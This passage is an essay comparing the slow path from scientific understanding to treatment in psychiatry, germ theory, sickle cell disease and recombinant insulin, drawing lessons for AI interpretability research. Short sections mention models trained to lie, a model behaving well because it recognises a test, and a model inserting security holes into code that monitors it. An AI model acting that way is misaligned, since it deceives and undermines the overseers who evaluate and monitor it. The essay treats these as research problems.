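Treatments are a fairer test, and their record is also weak. *Finding new and better treatments for psychiatric disorders* (Paul and Potter, 2023) says that current drugs are safer and easier to tolerate than the first generation but arguably no more effective. NIMH's own large trials found that medicines worked less well in ordinary care than doctors had thought. Insel does point to one real advance. Young people who have had a first psychotic episode do better when doctors combine medication with psychological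 therapy, family involvement and help with school or work. Researchers established this by comparing kinds of care, without knowing what causes psychosis.

### Drugs that doctors found by accident

Psychiatry's main drugs were in use before anyone could explain how they worked. *Antipsychotic drugs at 75* traces chlorpromazine, the first modern antipsychotic, to a French company's failed search for a malaria drug in the 1940s. Some of the compounds were good antihistamines that also made people drowsy. Henri Laborit, a navy surgeon, was looking for a way to protect patients from surgical shock. In February 1952 he and two colleagues reported that chlorpromazine, a new compound from this family, left patients awake but with a "disinterest" in their surroundings, and they suggested trying it in psychiatry.

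*The ethics of clinical innovation in psychopharmacology* describes similar origins for the other drugs. Doctors noticed that iproniazid, a tuberculosis drug, improved patients' moods. Chemists developed the first tricyclic antidepressant, a relative of chlorpromazine, to treat schizophrenia, but a clinician saw that it relieved depression instead. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade tried lithium on a few manic patients in 1949.

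Physiologists later tried to explain how these drugs worked by giving them to animals and measuring changes in serotonin and norepinephrine, chemicals that carry signals between neurons. Julius Axelrod shared a Nobel Prize in 1970 for work that included showing how antidepressants stop neurons from reabsorbing such chemicals. But how a drug relieves a symptom is weak evidence about what caused the symptom. Aspirin can relieve a headache, but that does not show that the patient lacked aspirin. Knowing the mechanism still helped chemists refine the drugs. Fluoxetine and its relatives, which reached patients in the 1980s, act mainly on serotonin and cause fewer side effects than the tricyclics, but they do not generally work better.

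"Chance" also leaves out psychiatrists' need for a trustworthy way to find out whether a treatment worked. Lobotomy and insulin comas had looked like breakthroughs too. In 1956 NIMH set up a centre to work out how to test drugs fairly, including whether to use placebos and how long to wait for an improvement. Its staff confirmed that chlorpromazine beat a placebo. Psychiatrists could then gain some control over psychosis without knowing how the drug worked. This control still falls short of the definition used for the other histories, since antipsychotics have serious side effects and fail to relieve psychosis in about 30% of people with schizophrenia.

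### What 287 regions of the genome explain

Genetics seemed the most promising way to stop relying on chance. Schizophrenia affects about 1% of people during their lives, and twin studies attribute 60 to 80% of the variation in susceptibility to inherited differences. In the late 1980s, researchers thought they had found a stretch of DNA behind bipolar disorder in an Amish community, but it was a false lead. Geneticists then moved to much larger studies, in which they compare patients with other people at millions of positions where human DNA commonly varies and look for variants that are more common in patients. Because running so many tests can produce false positives, as with the dead salmon, they usually accept only results that chance would produce less than once in 20 million tests.

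Trubetskoy, Pardiñas and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping genomic loci implicates genes and synaptic biology in schizophrenia*, examined up to 76,755 people with schizophrenia and 243,649 without. They found 287 regions of the genome associated with the disorder, and a paper from June 2026 still describes their sample as the largest. The effects are tiny. Owen, Legge and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic findings in schizophrenia and their implications*, give an average odds ratio of 1.06, where

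odds = risk / (1 − risk)

and the odds ratio is the number by which a variant multiplies the odds. A person with a 1% risk has odds of about 0.0101. Multiplying by 1.06 gives 0.0107, which is a risk of 1.06%. Put differently, a variant found on 30% of the chromosomes of healthy people would turn up on about 31.2% of patients'. All 287 regions together account for only 2 to 3% of the variation in susceptibility, and recent estimates put the number of contributing variants at 10,000 or more.

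A gene whose variants have small effects can still be the target of a powerful drug. Statins lower cholesterol a great deal, though common variants near the gene for the enzyme they block change it only slightly. *Identifying drug targets for schizophrenia through gene prioritization* notes that human genetic evidence supported 63% of the drugs that US regulators approved between 2013 and 2022. The greater difficulty is working out what the variants do. Trubetskoy and colleagues named 120 genes that probably underlie some of the associations, but they found a likely causal variant within the gene itself for only 16. The genes are active in neurons throughout most of the brain, and many affect synapses, which is too general to guide drug design. Schizophrenia also shares much of its inherited risk with other diagnoses. Its genetic correlation with bipolar disorder is about 0.7, where 1 would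 mean that the same variants matter in the same proportions.

Rare mutations offer clearer starting points, because some raise the odds of illness many times. Several of these mutations damage receptors for glutamate, another chemical signal, and chemists know how to make drugs that act on these receptors. But Paul and Potter report that drugs meant to strengthen one such receptor have done little for any core symptom. Patients may have needed the drugs years earlier, while their brains were still developing.

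### The C4 gene

In January 2016 a team led by Steve McCarroll at the Broad Institute and Harvard reported a possible mechanism behind a genetic association with schizophrenia. The strongest signal in earlier studies came from a region of chromosome 6 with many immune genes. NIMH's *Schizophrenia’s Strongest Known Genetic Risk Deconstructed* describes how the team suspected one of them, C4, because people carry different numbers of copies of it in different forms. Using genetic data from 65,000 people and about 700 postmortem brains, the team found that the more a person's versions of the gene raised production of one form, C4A, the higher the risk of schizophrenia.

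They then found in mice that C4 helps mark synapses for removal while the brain matures. Human brains also prune synapses in the teenage years, and schizophrenia usually appears soon afterwards, so too much C4 might cause too much pruning. NIMH's acting director, Bruce Cuthbert, said the finding "changes the game" and made new treatments and even prevention conceivable.

Ten years later, nobody has turned it into a treatment. *Peripheral complement C4 protein in schizophrenia*, from May 2026, still describes schizophrenia as lacking any drug that alters its course. One reason is that much of the pruning is over by the time doctors can diagnose the disorder, so they would have to treat healthy teenagers. The strongest common variant in the 2022 study has an odds ratio of 1.23, which would raise a 1% risk to about 1.2%. If doctors gave 1,000 carriers a drug that interferes with part of the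 immune system, about 988 of them would never have become ill without it.

The mechanism is also less certain than it seemed. The usual explanation is that immune cells called microglia remove synapses that C4 has helped to mark. Gockel, Nieves-Rivera and colleagues, in *Schizophrenia-associated complement C4 impairs synaptic connectivity* (2026), studied mice that make extra C4. These mice have fewer synapses, but their microglia made less contact with synapses. A drug that stopped microglia from pruning might therefore not address the actual problem.

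### Electrodes for depression

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place thin electrodes deep in the brain and connect them to a battery in the chest. Its use for depression came from brain scans, which had suggested that a small area called the subcallosal cingulate was overactive in severe depression and became less active when patients recovered. In 2005 Helen Mayberg and colleagues stimulated this area in six people whom no other treatment had helped, and four improved markedly for months.

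A company-sponsored trial called BROADEN then implanted electrodes in 90 patients and at first switched them on in only 60. After six months, 20% of the stimulated patients had responded, against 17% of the others. The sponsor stopped recruiting early. An American trial of a different target had an equally disappointing result. All the BROADEN patients later received stimulation, and about half had responded after two years. That might reflect a slow benefit or better settings, but without an untreated group for comparison, the trial couldn't rule out that these patients would have recovered anyway.

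Dutch researchers reversed the order. They first spent up to a year adjusting the settings for 25 patients, ten of whom responded. They then switched the current on and off in 16 of the 25 without telling them when it was on. Depression scores were much lower with the current on (13.6) than with it off (23.1). This is good evidence that stimulation helps some people, although patients may have guessed from how they felt whether the current was on.

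The same technique is an established treatment for Parkinson's disease, where a doctor can change the current and often see a tremor shrink within minutes. With depression, a doctor may wait weeks to judge one setting among thousands. In 2023 a group including Mayberg reported that signals recorded through the implanted electrodes changed as patients recovered. If the finding holds up in more than a handful of people, doctors would have a faster guide than questionnaires.

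### Three treatments that broke the pattern

The clearest case of a treatment that came from understanding a mechanism is in sleep medicine. In 1998 two teams discovered orexins, signalling molecules made by a small cluster of neurons deep in the brain. Within two years, researchers had traced inherited narcolepsy in dogs to a broken orexin receptor, produced similar attacks in mice by removing the orexin gene, and found that people with the main form of narcolepsy had lost most of their orexin neurons. These findings suggested that blocking orexin might help people with insomnia. The first drug to do this, suvorexant, won US approval in 2014, and two more followed by 2022, though their benefits are modest.

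Patients with narcolepsy need the opposite, a drug that activates the receptor. In a 112-patient trial of Takeda's oveporexton, those on the middle doses could stay awake in a quiet room more than 20 minutes longer than before treatment, while those on placebo did not improve. In July 2025 the company reported success in two larger trials.

Postpartum depression is the second case. The body turns the hormone progesterone into allopregnanolone, which strengthens the brain's main inhibitory signal. Allopregnanolone levels rise during pregnancy and fall sharply after birth. Mice lacking part of the receptor it acts on neglected or killed their young, and drugs resembling allopregnanolone restored their care. Paul and Potter report that a 60-hour infusion of allopregnanolone, under the name brexanolone, rapidly improved symptoms in about 70% of women treated. US regulators approved brexanolone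 in 2019 and a related pill, zuranolone, in 2023. The maker stopped selling the cumbersome infusion at the end of 2024. Regulators declined to approve the pill for major depression in general, where patients can't be identified by a comparable hormonal trigger.

The third case combines luck with design. In the 1990s Eli Lilly tested xanomeline as a treatment for memory loss in Alzheimer's disease. Investigators noticed that patients' hallucinations and delusions also faded. They had not planned to test for this, so a small trial in schizophrenia had to confirm it. Xanomeline activates receptors for the signalling chemical acetylcholine, and it upset patients' stomachs because the gut has similar receptors. Developers reasoned from this mechanism to a solution, adding trospium, which blocks these receptors but hardly enters the brain.

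In September 2024, US regulators approved the combination, the first new drug for schizophrenia in decades that does not act on dopamine receptors. In one of the main trials, symptom scores fell by 21.2 points with the drug and 11.6 with placebo. A 2025 trial that added it to patients' existing antipsychotics did not show a clear benefit. Paul and Potter are optimistic about new drugs, but Paul worked for Karuna, the company that developed the combination.

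### Why the gap is so wide

Insel's explanation in 2013 was that psychiatrists had not defined their target. Their diagnostic manual, the DSM, groups patients by symptoms, and *Debating DSM-5* quotes his complaint that this resembles classifying illnesses by "the nature of chest pain". He granted that the manual was reliable, meaning doctors can apply its labels consistently, but doubted that the labels correspond to distinct diseases. A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. That allows 227 combinations, and two patients may share only one symptom.

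Such a mixture can hide a good treatment. For 80% power, a trial needs roughly

patients per group = 16 × (spread of scores / average benefit)²

Suppose symptom scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a drug lowers them by 10 points in one fifth of patients and does nothing for the rest. A trial with only the patients the drug helps would need about 16 people per group, but researchers can't select those patients without a laboratory test. In a trial with all patients, the average benefit falls to 2 points and each group needs about 400 people.

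The orexin case fits this explanation, since doctors can confirm the main form of narcolepsy by measuring orexin in spinal fluid. But chlorpromazine and xanomeline both worked in patients whom doctors had grouped by symptoms alone. Vague categories therefore seem to hinder the search for causes more than the search for treatments.

Animal models have a related weakness. Researchers can see a narcoleptic dog collapse, but they cannot ask a mouse whether it feels hopeless, so they often accepted a behavioural test as a model of depression because existing antidepressants changed the result. Paul and Potter point out that such a test mostly finds more drugs of the same kind.

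Researchers also have little access to living brains, and often could not confirm that a failed drug had reached its target at an adequate dose. When they couldn't, they had no way to learn from the trial whether the idea behind the drug was wrong. A drug's effect is also hard to measure, because patients on placebo commonly improve by 60 to 80% as much as those on the drug. But limited access can't be the whole explanation, because geneticists could read DNA from hundreds of thousands of people and still found only thousands of small influences that they could not assemble into a mechanism.

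### Which of these problems AI shares

Interpretability researchers don't have psychiatry's problem of access. They can check directly whether a steering pattern changed the activations it was meant to change, so they learn more from a failed experiment than psychiatrists learn from a failed drug trial. They can also experiment on the very model they care about. But they face something like the animal-model problem when they train a small model to lie and study it as a stand-in, because lying that researchers trained into a model may work differently from lying that arose by itself.

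Schizophrenia genetics suggests that full access to a system may not show researchers how to change it. If a model's honesty depends on thousands of weak influences, researchers could list them all and still have nothing useful to adjust. Some traits may be simpler, since Anthropic's researchers changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in tests using a single pattern of activations.

The closest parallel with psychiatry is the undefined target. There is no agreed laboratory test for whether a model is "aligned", and developers judge it from a list of behaviours, much as psychiatrists judge depression. Two models with the same score may have different faults, and a method that fixes one fault may look useless when its results are averaged across models with different faults. A model that behaves well because it recognises the test resembles a patient who tells the doctor what the doctor hopes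 to hear.

Paul and Potter recommend testing drugs on narrower problems, such as the loss of pleasure, instead of whole syndromes. AI developers can likewise test treatments on a narrow problem, such as a model adding security holes to the code that monitors it. They can repeat such a trial thousands of times a day, with an untreated copy of the model as the control, and could find useful treatments by trial and error long before they can explain why they work. But they would still need to know that the model behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test.

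## Microscopes, germs and sickle cell disease

Psychiatrists still lack an agreed explanation of schizophrenia, but researchers had found the exact cause of sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, by 1957. Even so, regulators did not approve the first treatment that edits patients' genes until 2023. Microscopes took even longer to change medicine. The Dutch merchant Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria in 1676, but doctors had few drugs that could kill them inside a patient until the 1930s and 1940s.

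*Neural networks and the human body*, a blog post that compares interpretability with medicine, attributes false theories of disease mainly to a lack of tools, since the ancient Greeks couldn't discover microbes without a microscope. But Europeans had microscopes for more than two centuries before most doctors accepted that microbes cause disease.

### Why people forgot Leeuwenhoek's microbes

In *Micrographia* (1665), Robert Hooke mostly drew magnified views of familiar things, and he used the word "cell" for the tiny boxes he saw in cork. Leeuwenhoek, who made his own lenses, found living things that nobody had suspected. He judged that 100 of the smallest creatures in pepper-water, laid end to end, would not span a grain of sand, and he took 80 such grains to make an inch. Each creature was therefore less than 1/8000 of an inch long, or about three thousandths of a millimetre, which is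 a typical size for bacteria.

*The unseen world* (Lane, 2015) describes how hard it was for anyone else to check Leeuwenhoek's observations. The Royal Society in London asked the botanist Nehemiah Grew to repeat them, but he failed. Hooke succeeded in 1677, on his third attempt. Leeuwenhoek refused to explain his methods, and his single-lens microscopes strained the eyes. Most people preferred microscopes with two lenses, which were more comfortable but distorted the image and added false colours. Some microscopists also reported tiny people crouching in semen, which damaged trust in the instrument. In the 1750s the taxonomist Carl Linnaeus put all microbes into one group called *Chaos*.

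According to Lane, most of Leeuwenhoek's discoveries were forgotten for 150 years. In 1981, Brian Ford found some of Leeuwenhoek's specimens at the Royal Society and photographed them through one of the surviving microscopes. The pictures showed details smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre, so Leeuwenhoek could have seen bacteria. Unlike the convincing but false findings from brain scanning, his finding was real, but it looked false because so few people could reproduce it.

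### Lenses, stains and pure cultures

In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister, a London wine merchant, published a way to combine microscope lenses that removed most of the blur and false colour. By the end of that decade, Matthias Schleiden and Theodor Schwann were arguing that all plants and animals consist of cells.

Seeing a microbe clearly still did not show that it caused a disease. Many doctors attributed epidemics to bad air, and a microbe in a sick person's body could just as well be a result of the illness. The Italian anatomist Filippo Pacini described the cholera bacterium in 1854, but few people noticed. Around 1860 Louis Pasteur made the idea that germs cause disease more plausible by showing that microbes cause fermentation, and that boiled broth stays free of them if dust cannot reach it.

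Bacteria are also nearly transparent, so they are hard to find in a slice of tissue. Synthetic dyes made them visible. An editorial from October 1882, *A “Rod” in Pickle for the Bacillus Tuberculosis*, reported that aniline stains were revealing bacteria "daily" in tissue from many diseases.

*Animal Experiments in Biomedical Research* credits the German doctor Robert Koch and his associates with methods for photographing microbes, staining them and growing them on solid surfaces. Different species mix in a liquid, but on a solid surface each bacterium stays where it lands and multiplies into a visible spot, so a researcher can pick out a single species. Koch could then take a microbe from a sick animal, grow it alone, inject it into a healthy animal and see whether the same disease followed. Finding a microbe in every patient shows only a correlation, as a successful probe does, but injecting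 the microbe tests whether it causes the disease. Koch used these methods to identify the bacteria behind anthrax, tuberculosis and, 30 years after Pacini, cholera.

### Control before germ theory

People had already learned to prevent two major diseases without an accepted explanation of either. The English doctor Edward Jenner knew of a rural belief that people who had caught cowpox, a mild disease, were safe from smallpox. In 1796 he scratched material from a cowpox sore into a boy's arm. Some weeks later he did the same with material from a smallpox sore, and the boy stayed well. Vaccination spread through Europe within a few years, almost a century before anyone discovered viruses, and it eventually eradicated smallpox.

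John Snow, a London doctor, suspected that cholera spread through drinking water. During the epidemic of 1854 he compared the customers of two water companies whose pipes ran through the same streets. The Southwark and Vauxhall company took its water from a stretch of the Thames full of sewage, while the Lambeth company had moved its intake upstream. Snow found 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses among Southwark and Vauxhall's customers and 37 among Lambeth's. Bad air could not explain the difference, because the two companies' customers were neighbours and breathed the same air.

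Snow proposed a mechanism for cholera, a poison that multiplies in the gut, and he was roughly right, but the authorities rejected it. A few years later Parliament paid for new sewers largely because the Thames stank, at a time when many officials thought the smell itself caused disease. The sewers still helped to rid London of cholera.

### From bacteria to antibiotics

Once researchers had identified the bacteria, some treatments followed quickly. Emil von Behring and his colleagues developed a diphtheria antitoxin made from horse serum, and doctors were using it widely by the mid-1890s. Tuberculosis was much harder to treat. Koch announced a remedy in 1890, eight years after he had found the cause, but it failed. Disinfectants killed the bacteria in a dish, but a dose strong enough to kill them in a lung would also have killed the patient.

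Doctors needed a poison that harms bacteria and spares human cells. Paul Ehrlich's team found one for syphilis in 1909, and sulfa drugs followed in the 1930s. Alexander Fleming noticed by accident in 1928 that a mould killed the bacteria in one of his dishes, but he could not purify the active substance, penicillin. A team at Oxford did so around 1940, and factories were making it in bulk by 1944. Streptomycin, the first antibiotic to work against tuberculosis, came in the 1940s, about 60 years after Koch explained the disease. Penicillin disrupts the way bacteria build their cell walls, which human cells don't have, but nobody knew this when doctors began to prescribe it.

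### How one amino acid blocks a blood vessel

In sickle cell disease, red blood cells bend into stiff crescents. James Herrick, a Chicago doctor, described the first case in 1910, and by 1927 researchers had shown that the cells change shape when they run short of oxygen. According to Eaton (*Hemoglobin S polymerization and sickle cell disease*, 2019), the chemist Linus Pauling heard about this at a dinner in 1945 and guessed at once that haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, was defective.

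Pauling's team needed four years to prove it. They placed haemoglobin in an electric field, where proteins move at different speeds depending on their charge, and found that the patients' haemoglobin was more positively charged than normal. Haemoglobin from the patients' parents behaved like an equal mixture of the two kinds, which fits a disease that children develop only if they inherit a faulty gene from both parents. The team published the result in 1949 under the title "Sickle cell anemia, a molecular disease". In 1957 Vernon Ingram found that one of the protein's amino acids, glutamic acid, is replaced by another, valine. A difference in a single letter of the gene causes this replacement. *Sickle cell disease 115 years later* calls the disease the first genetic disorder with a fully explained molecular basis.

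Glutamic acid is negatively charged and mixes well with water, but valine is uncharged and mixes poorly with it, so valine leaves a sticky patch on the protein's surface. When haemoglobin releases its oxygen it changes shape, and the patch can then attach to a neighbouring molecule. The molecules join into long fibres, which stretch and stiffen the cell. Stiff cells get stuck in the narrowest blood vessels, and the tissue beyond them runs out of oxygen. This causes crises of severe pain, and repeated blockages damage the patient's organs.

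Eaton and his colleagues found that timing matters a great deal. The first fibre takes a while to form, but new fibres then sprout from its surface and their number grows exponentially. Most cells escape the narrow vessels before this happens. The delay depends very steeply on how concentrated the haemoglobin is:

delay ≈ constant / concentration³⁰

If a cell takes in water and its haemoglobin becomes 10% less concentrated, the delay grows by a factor of 1 / 0.9³⁰, or about 24. A treatment therefore only has to slow the formation of fibres. One natural way to do this is with fetal haemoglobin, the type babies make before birth, which mostly stays out of the fibres. Researchers noticed as early as 1948 that it seemed to protect newborns.

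### Why patients waited so long for a treatment

More than half a century after Ingram's discovery, Pace, Ofori-Acquah and Peterson (2012), in *Sickle Cell Disease*, wrote that progress in treatment had not kept up with the early advances in molecular genetics. Patients were living longer mainly because of penicillin, vaccines and blood transfusions, none of which came from knowing about the amino acid.

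Hydroxyurea, which doctors already used against cancer, was the first drug to change the course of the disease. *Development of curative therapies for sickle cell disease* describes a trial of 299 adults in which those on hydroxyurea had a median of 2.5 crises a year, compared with 4.5 on placebo. US regulators approved it in 1998. It raises fetal haemoglobin, but researchers still don't fully understand how.

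Voxelotor came much more directly from the explanation. It makes haemoglobin hold on to its oxygen, which keeps fibres from forming. US regulators approved it in 2019, but the manufacturer withdrew it worldwide in September 2024 after several patients had died, according to Kansal (2025) in *Curing Sickle Cell Disease by Allogeneic Hematopoietic Stem Cell (HSC) Transplantation*. A transplant of blood stem cells from a matched brother or sister cures more than 90% of recipients, but only about 18% of patients have a matched donor.

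Casgevy, the gene-editing treatment of 2023, treats sickle cell disease without correcting the mutation. O’Hanlon Cohrt and O’Dea (2026), in *Clinical Trial Landscape of Gene-Edited Autologous Hematopoietic Stem Cells*, trace the treatment to the observation that some people keep making fetal haemoglobin as adults and have milder disease. Geneticists compared people's DNA and found a gene, BCL11A, whose protein normally shuts off fetal haemoglobin after birth. Disabling the gene throughout the blood system would be harmful, because some immune cells need it to develop. Casgevy instead targets a stretch of DNA that boosts BCL11A only in cells that are turning into red blood cells. Doctors collect a patient's blood stem cells, and a laboratory cuts this stretch with CRISPR, a tool that can cut DNA at a chosen place. The cell repairs the cut imperfectly, which disables the booster. The patient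 then receives chemotherapy to clear out the old bone marrow, and doctors infuse the edited cells. These produce red cells with enough fetal haemoglobin to keep fibres from forming in time to do harm.

According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), 29 of the 31 patients whom doctors had followed for long enough went at least a year without a severe crisis. In July 2026 the FDA (2026) extended Casgevy's approval from patients aged 12 and over to children as young as two. Casgevy controls the disease reliably, but patients still need the full preparatory treatment, and the side effects are serious. McMains (2026) reports in *New gene therapy for sickle cell* that companies can take six months or longer to prepare the cells for treatments of this kind, although a Boston team testing a different gene therapy has cut the average to seven weeks. Few of the nearly eight million people with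 the disease live near a hospital that could treat them.

Correcting the mutation itself has proved harder, because the cell must copy in the right letter rather than just make a faulty repair. *CRISPR-Based Gene Therapies* describes a trial that the company Graphite Bio halted in early 2023, after the first patient had persistently low blood counts and needed transfusions. Newer tools called base editors can change single letters. They cannot make this correction, but they can turn the sickle gene into a different, harmless variant.

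For decades, researchers therefore had a nearly complete explanation of the disease but no safe way to intervene. They needed more knowledge as well as new equipment. CRISPR would have been much less useful without the work on BCL11A, whose role researchers established only around 2008. Pace and colleagues argued that the focus on one faulty gene had held the field back. They had a point, since the best place to intervene turned out to be in a different gene.

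### A shorter wait for cystic fibrosis

In 1989 geneticists found the gene behind cystic fibrosis. It encodes a channel that lets chloride out of cells, and when the channel fails, thick mucus collects in the lungs and bacteria thrive in it. Researchers soon tried to deliver working copies of the gene to patients' airways, but the benefits were weak or brief.

The first drug aimed at the faulty protein in cystic fibrosis, ivacaftor, won US approval in 2012, 23 years after the discovery of the gene. Chemists found it by testing more than 200,000 compounds on cells, a search they could set up because they knew which channel to measure. The drug holds the channel open, so it helps patients whose channels reach the cell surface but stay shut. At first that meant only about 4% of patients. Most of the others have a mutation that makes the protein misfold, so little of it reaches the surface, and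 they had to wait for drug combinations. US regulators approved one in 2019 that suits about 90% of patients.

Drugs may have done better here than in sickle cell disease partly because they have less protein to act on. A cell has relatively few of these channels, whereas a patient's blood contains hundreds of grams of haemoglobin, so a drug that must attach to much of it requires a large dose.

### Networks that researchers can edit at once

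If researchers traced a fault in a neural network to a single weight, they could change it within minutes, test the edited copy on thousands of inputs and go back to the original if something else broke. So the long wait for a gene-editing tool is a poor guide to how long interpretability will take to give researchers control over neural networks. Anyone who includes sickle cell disease in a base rate of slow sciences should discount most of that delay.

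But quick editing leads to quick control only if researchers know what to edit. Sickle cell disease has an unusually simple cause, one wrong letter in one gene, while the causes of a model's faults may be as scattered as those of schizophrenia. *Neural networks and the human body* suggests finding the parts of a model responsible for racism and removing them. But if those parts are also useful, removing them would be like disabling BCL11A in every blood cell. Developers might instead need a change that, like editing the booster, takes effect only where the fault occurs. They can at least look for unwanted effects in a copy of the model, whereas Graphite Bio discovered them in a patient.

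The microscope's delays are more relevant to interpretability, because most of them came before anyone knew what to treat. Superposition mixes features much as a liquid culture mixes species, and researchers hope to separate the features with sparse autoencoders. Koch could check his separation by injecting the isolated microbe and seeing whether it caused the disease. Interpretability researchers can run a similar test in seconds instead of days by steering a model with a feature.

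## Recombinant DNA, where control followed quickly

In 1973, when doctors could still do little about sickle cell disease, two Californian laboratories joined pieces of DNA in a test tube, put them into bacteria and found that the genes still worked. Biologists call this recombinant DNA. Within ten years, patients could inject human insulin made by bacteria. These are the main dates:

| Year | Event |
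|---|---|
| 1953 | James Watson and Francis Crick work out the double helix, the structure of DNA |
| 1961 to 1966 | Marshall Nirenberg's group and its rivals decipher the genetic code |
| 1970 | Hamilton Smith's group reports an enzyme that cuts DNA at a specific sequence |
| 1973 | Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and colleagues copy chosen genes in bacteria |
| 1975 | Scientists meet at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules |
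| 1978 | A team from the company Genentech and the City of Hope medical centre makes human insulin with bacteria |
| 1982 | US regulators approve the insulin |

### A code shared by nearly all life

DNA consists of two paired strands, each a long chain built from four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. A pairs with T and C with G, so either strand is enough to rebuild the other. Most genes known at the time specify proteins, which are chains built from 20 kinds of amino acid. To make a protein, a cell copies the gene into RNA, a similar molecule with U in place of T, then reads the RNA three letters at a time and adds one amino acid per triplet. Two letters would allow only 4² = 16 combinations, too few for 20 amino acids, but three allow 4³ = 64.

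Nirenberg (2004), in *Deciphering the genetic code*, recalls how his group worked out what the triplets stand for. In 1961 Heinrich Matthaei added RNA made only of U to extracts of broken bacteria. He ran 20 versions of the test, each with a different amino acid made radioactive. Only phenylalanine ended up in protein, so UUU had to stand for phenylalanine. The group later made all 64 triplets and tested each against all 20 amino acids, which took about a year. The group had used the gut bacterium *E. coli*, but the same code held for a frog and a hamster. Researchers have since found a few organisms with small variations.

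Bacteria and frogs share a genetic code, but that did not guarantee that a bacterium would accept a frog's gene. Many biologists suspected natural barriers between species, partly because bacteria destroy much of the foreign DNA that enters them.

### How to put a gene into a bacterium

Cohen, at Stanford, studied plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance from one bacterium to another. Boyer, at the University of California, San Francisco, studied restriction enzymes, which bacteria use to cut up the DNA of invading viruses. In November 1972 the two met at a conference in Hawaii and sketched an experiment on napkins in a delicatessen. Cohen (2013), in *DNA cloning*, describes the method, which works as follows:

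1. **Cut.** Boyer's enzyme, EcoRI, cuts DNA wherever it finds the six letters GAATTC. In a random sequence these occur about once every 4⁶ = 4,096 letters, so each fragment holds only a few genes. The enzyme cuts the two strands at slightly different places, which leaves four unpaired letters, AATT, at each end.
2. **Join.** AATT pairs with any other AATT end, whatever organism the DNA came from. Researchers mix the cut plasmids with the fragments they want to copy, and a second enzyme, ligase, seals the joints.
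3. **Insert.** Researchers treat bacteria with calcium, and a small share of them then take up a plasmid.
4. **Select.** The plasmid carries a gene for resistance to an antibiotic. Researchers spread the bacteria on a plate containing that antibiotic, which kills every cell without the plasmid.
5. **Copy.** Each survivor multiplies into a visible colony and copies the plasmid as it does so. At one division every 30 minutes, a single cell has about 17 million descendants after 12 hours.
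6. **Check.** Researchers extract the plasmids, cut them again with the same enzyme and sort the fragments by length, to see whether the new piece is there.

Selection matters most when success is rare. If only one bacterium in a million takes up a plasmid, a researcher who spreads 100 million bacteria on selective plates still gets about 100 colonies and can ignore the cells that didn't take it up.

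The two laboratories began in January 1973 and had the method working by March. They plated cells late in the evening, and Cohen checked the still-tiny colonies early the next morning. Cohen, Chang and colleagues published the result that November in *Construction of Biologically Functional Bacterial Plasmids In Vitro* (1973). By then they had also moved a penicillin-resistance gene into *E. coli* from a distantly related bacterium and copied frog DNA in it. The frog DNA gave the bacteria no antibiotic resistance, so the researchers had to identify it by its physical properties.

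Cohen and his colleague Annie Chang thought they had made their most useful plasmid, pSC101, by breaking up a larger one, but it was a natural plasmid that had contaminated their samples. The mistake did no harm because they needed only a plasmid that EcoRI cut once, that bacteria would copy and that carried a resistance gene, and they could check all three properties directly.

Other scientists worried that someone might create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg proposed a voluntary halt to certain experiments. The following February, the Asilomar Conference concluded that most work should go ahead with physical barriers and with bacteria that survive poorly outside a laboratory. It advised against a few experiments altogether, such as copying toxin genes. Its summary statement noted that the technique had no practical application "as yet".

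### Why insulin came in two halves

People with type 1 diabetes make too little insulin, a hormone that controls blood sugar. They had injected insulin from pigs and cattle since the 1920s. Genentech's *cloning insulin* reports that making a pound of insulin took 8,000 pounds of pancreas from 23,500 animals. The manufacturer Eli Lilly feared a shortage.

Insulin consists of a chain of 21 amino acids, A, and a chain of 30, B, linked by chemical bonds. Researchers had known the order of the amino acids since the 1950s, so the Genentech team could use the genetic code in reverse to work out DNA that would encode them. For example, the B chain starts with phenylalanine, valine and asparagine, which a chemist can write as TTT GTT AAT. All 51 amino acids need only 153 letters, plus signals for starting and stopping. The team assembled genes for the two chains chemically while its rivals were trying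 to copy natural ones. *Early Recombinant Protein Therapeutics* (DeMeyts, 2017) reports that researchers did not read the full human insulin gene until 1980, two years after bacteria had made human insulin from the synthetic genes.

The team practised on somatostatin, a hormone with only 14 amino acids, and succeeded in 1977. The US National Institutes of Health had refused to fund the attempt, considering it unrealistic.

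Insulin was harder because the pancreas first makes it as one longer chain, called proinsulin, and then cuts out the middle. *100 Years since the Discovery of Insulin* says that bacteria could build this chain but could not cut it correctly. The team therefore made insulin's two chains, A and B, in separate bacteria and joined them afterwards, which chemists already knew how to do. Chance and Frank, who worked at Lilly, add in *Research, Development, Production, and Safety of Biosynthetic Human Insulin* that safety was another reason. Neither chain works alone, so an escaped bacterium could not have produced an active hormone. In 1986 Lilly switched to making proinsulin in bacteria and cutting it with enzymes in the factory, which took fewer steps.

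Goeddel, Kleid and colleagues (1979), in *Expression in Escherichia coli of chemically synthesized genes for human insulin*, attached each short gene to the gene for a large bacterial protein, which made the product more stable. They linked the two parts with methionine, an amino acid that insulin lacks, so a chemical that cuts at methionine released the insulin chain undamaged. Since the bacterial part was about 1,000 amino acids long, only 2 to 3% of each fused protein was insulin.

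In August 1978 the team mixed the two chains and obtained about 20 billionths of a gram of insulin. A patient needs roughly a milligram a day, or 50,000 times as much. Time's *With a little help from E. coli* quoted a forecast that the product would reach pharmacies in two to five years. Genentech found a stronger genetic switch to raise the yield, and Lilly moved from 10-litre tanks to a 40,000-litre one by July 1981. The US approved the insulin in October 1982, just over four years after the team first produced it.

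Lilly also had to show that the product was safe. It compared the new insulin with insulin from a human pancreas, checking the amino acid sequence, the crystal structure and the effect on blood sugar in rabbits. It then tested 18,500 blood samples from about 3,400 patients for immune reactions to leftover bacterial proteins, and found no reactions that it could attribute to those proteins. This deployment assurance did not require understanding the whole bacterium, because Lilly purified the insulin and threw the rest away. AI developers can similarly use a separate program to check a model's mathematical proof, whatever the model's motives. They can't do this for a model that acts for its users all day, and they have no reference sample of a trustworthy model to compare it with.

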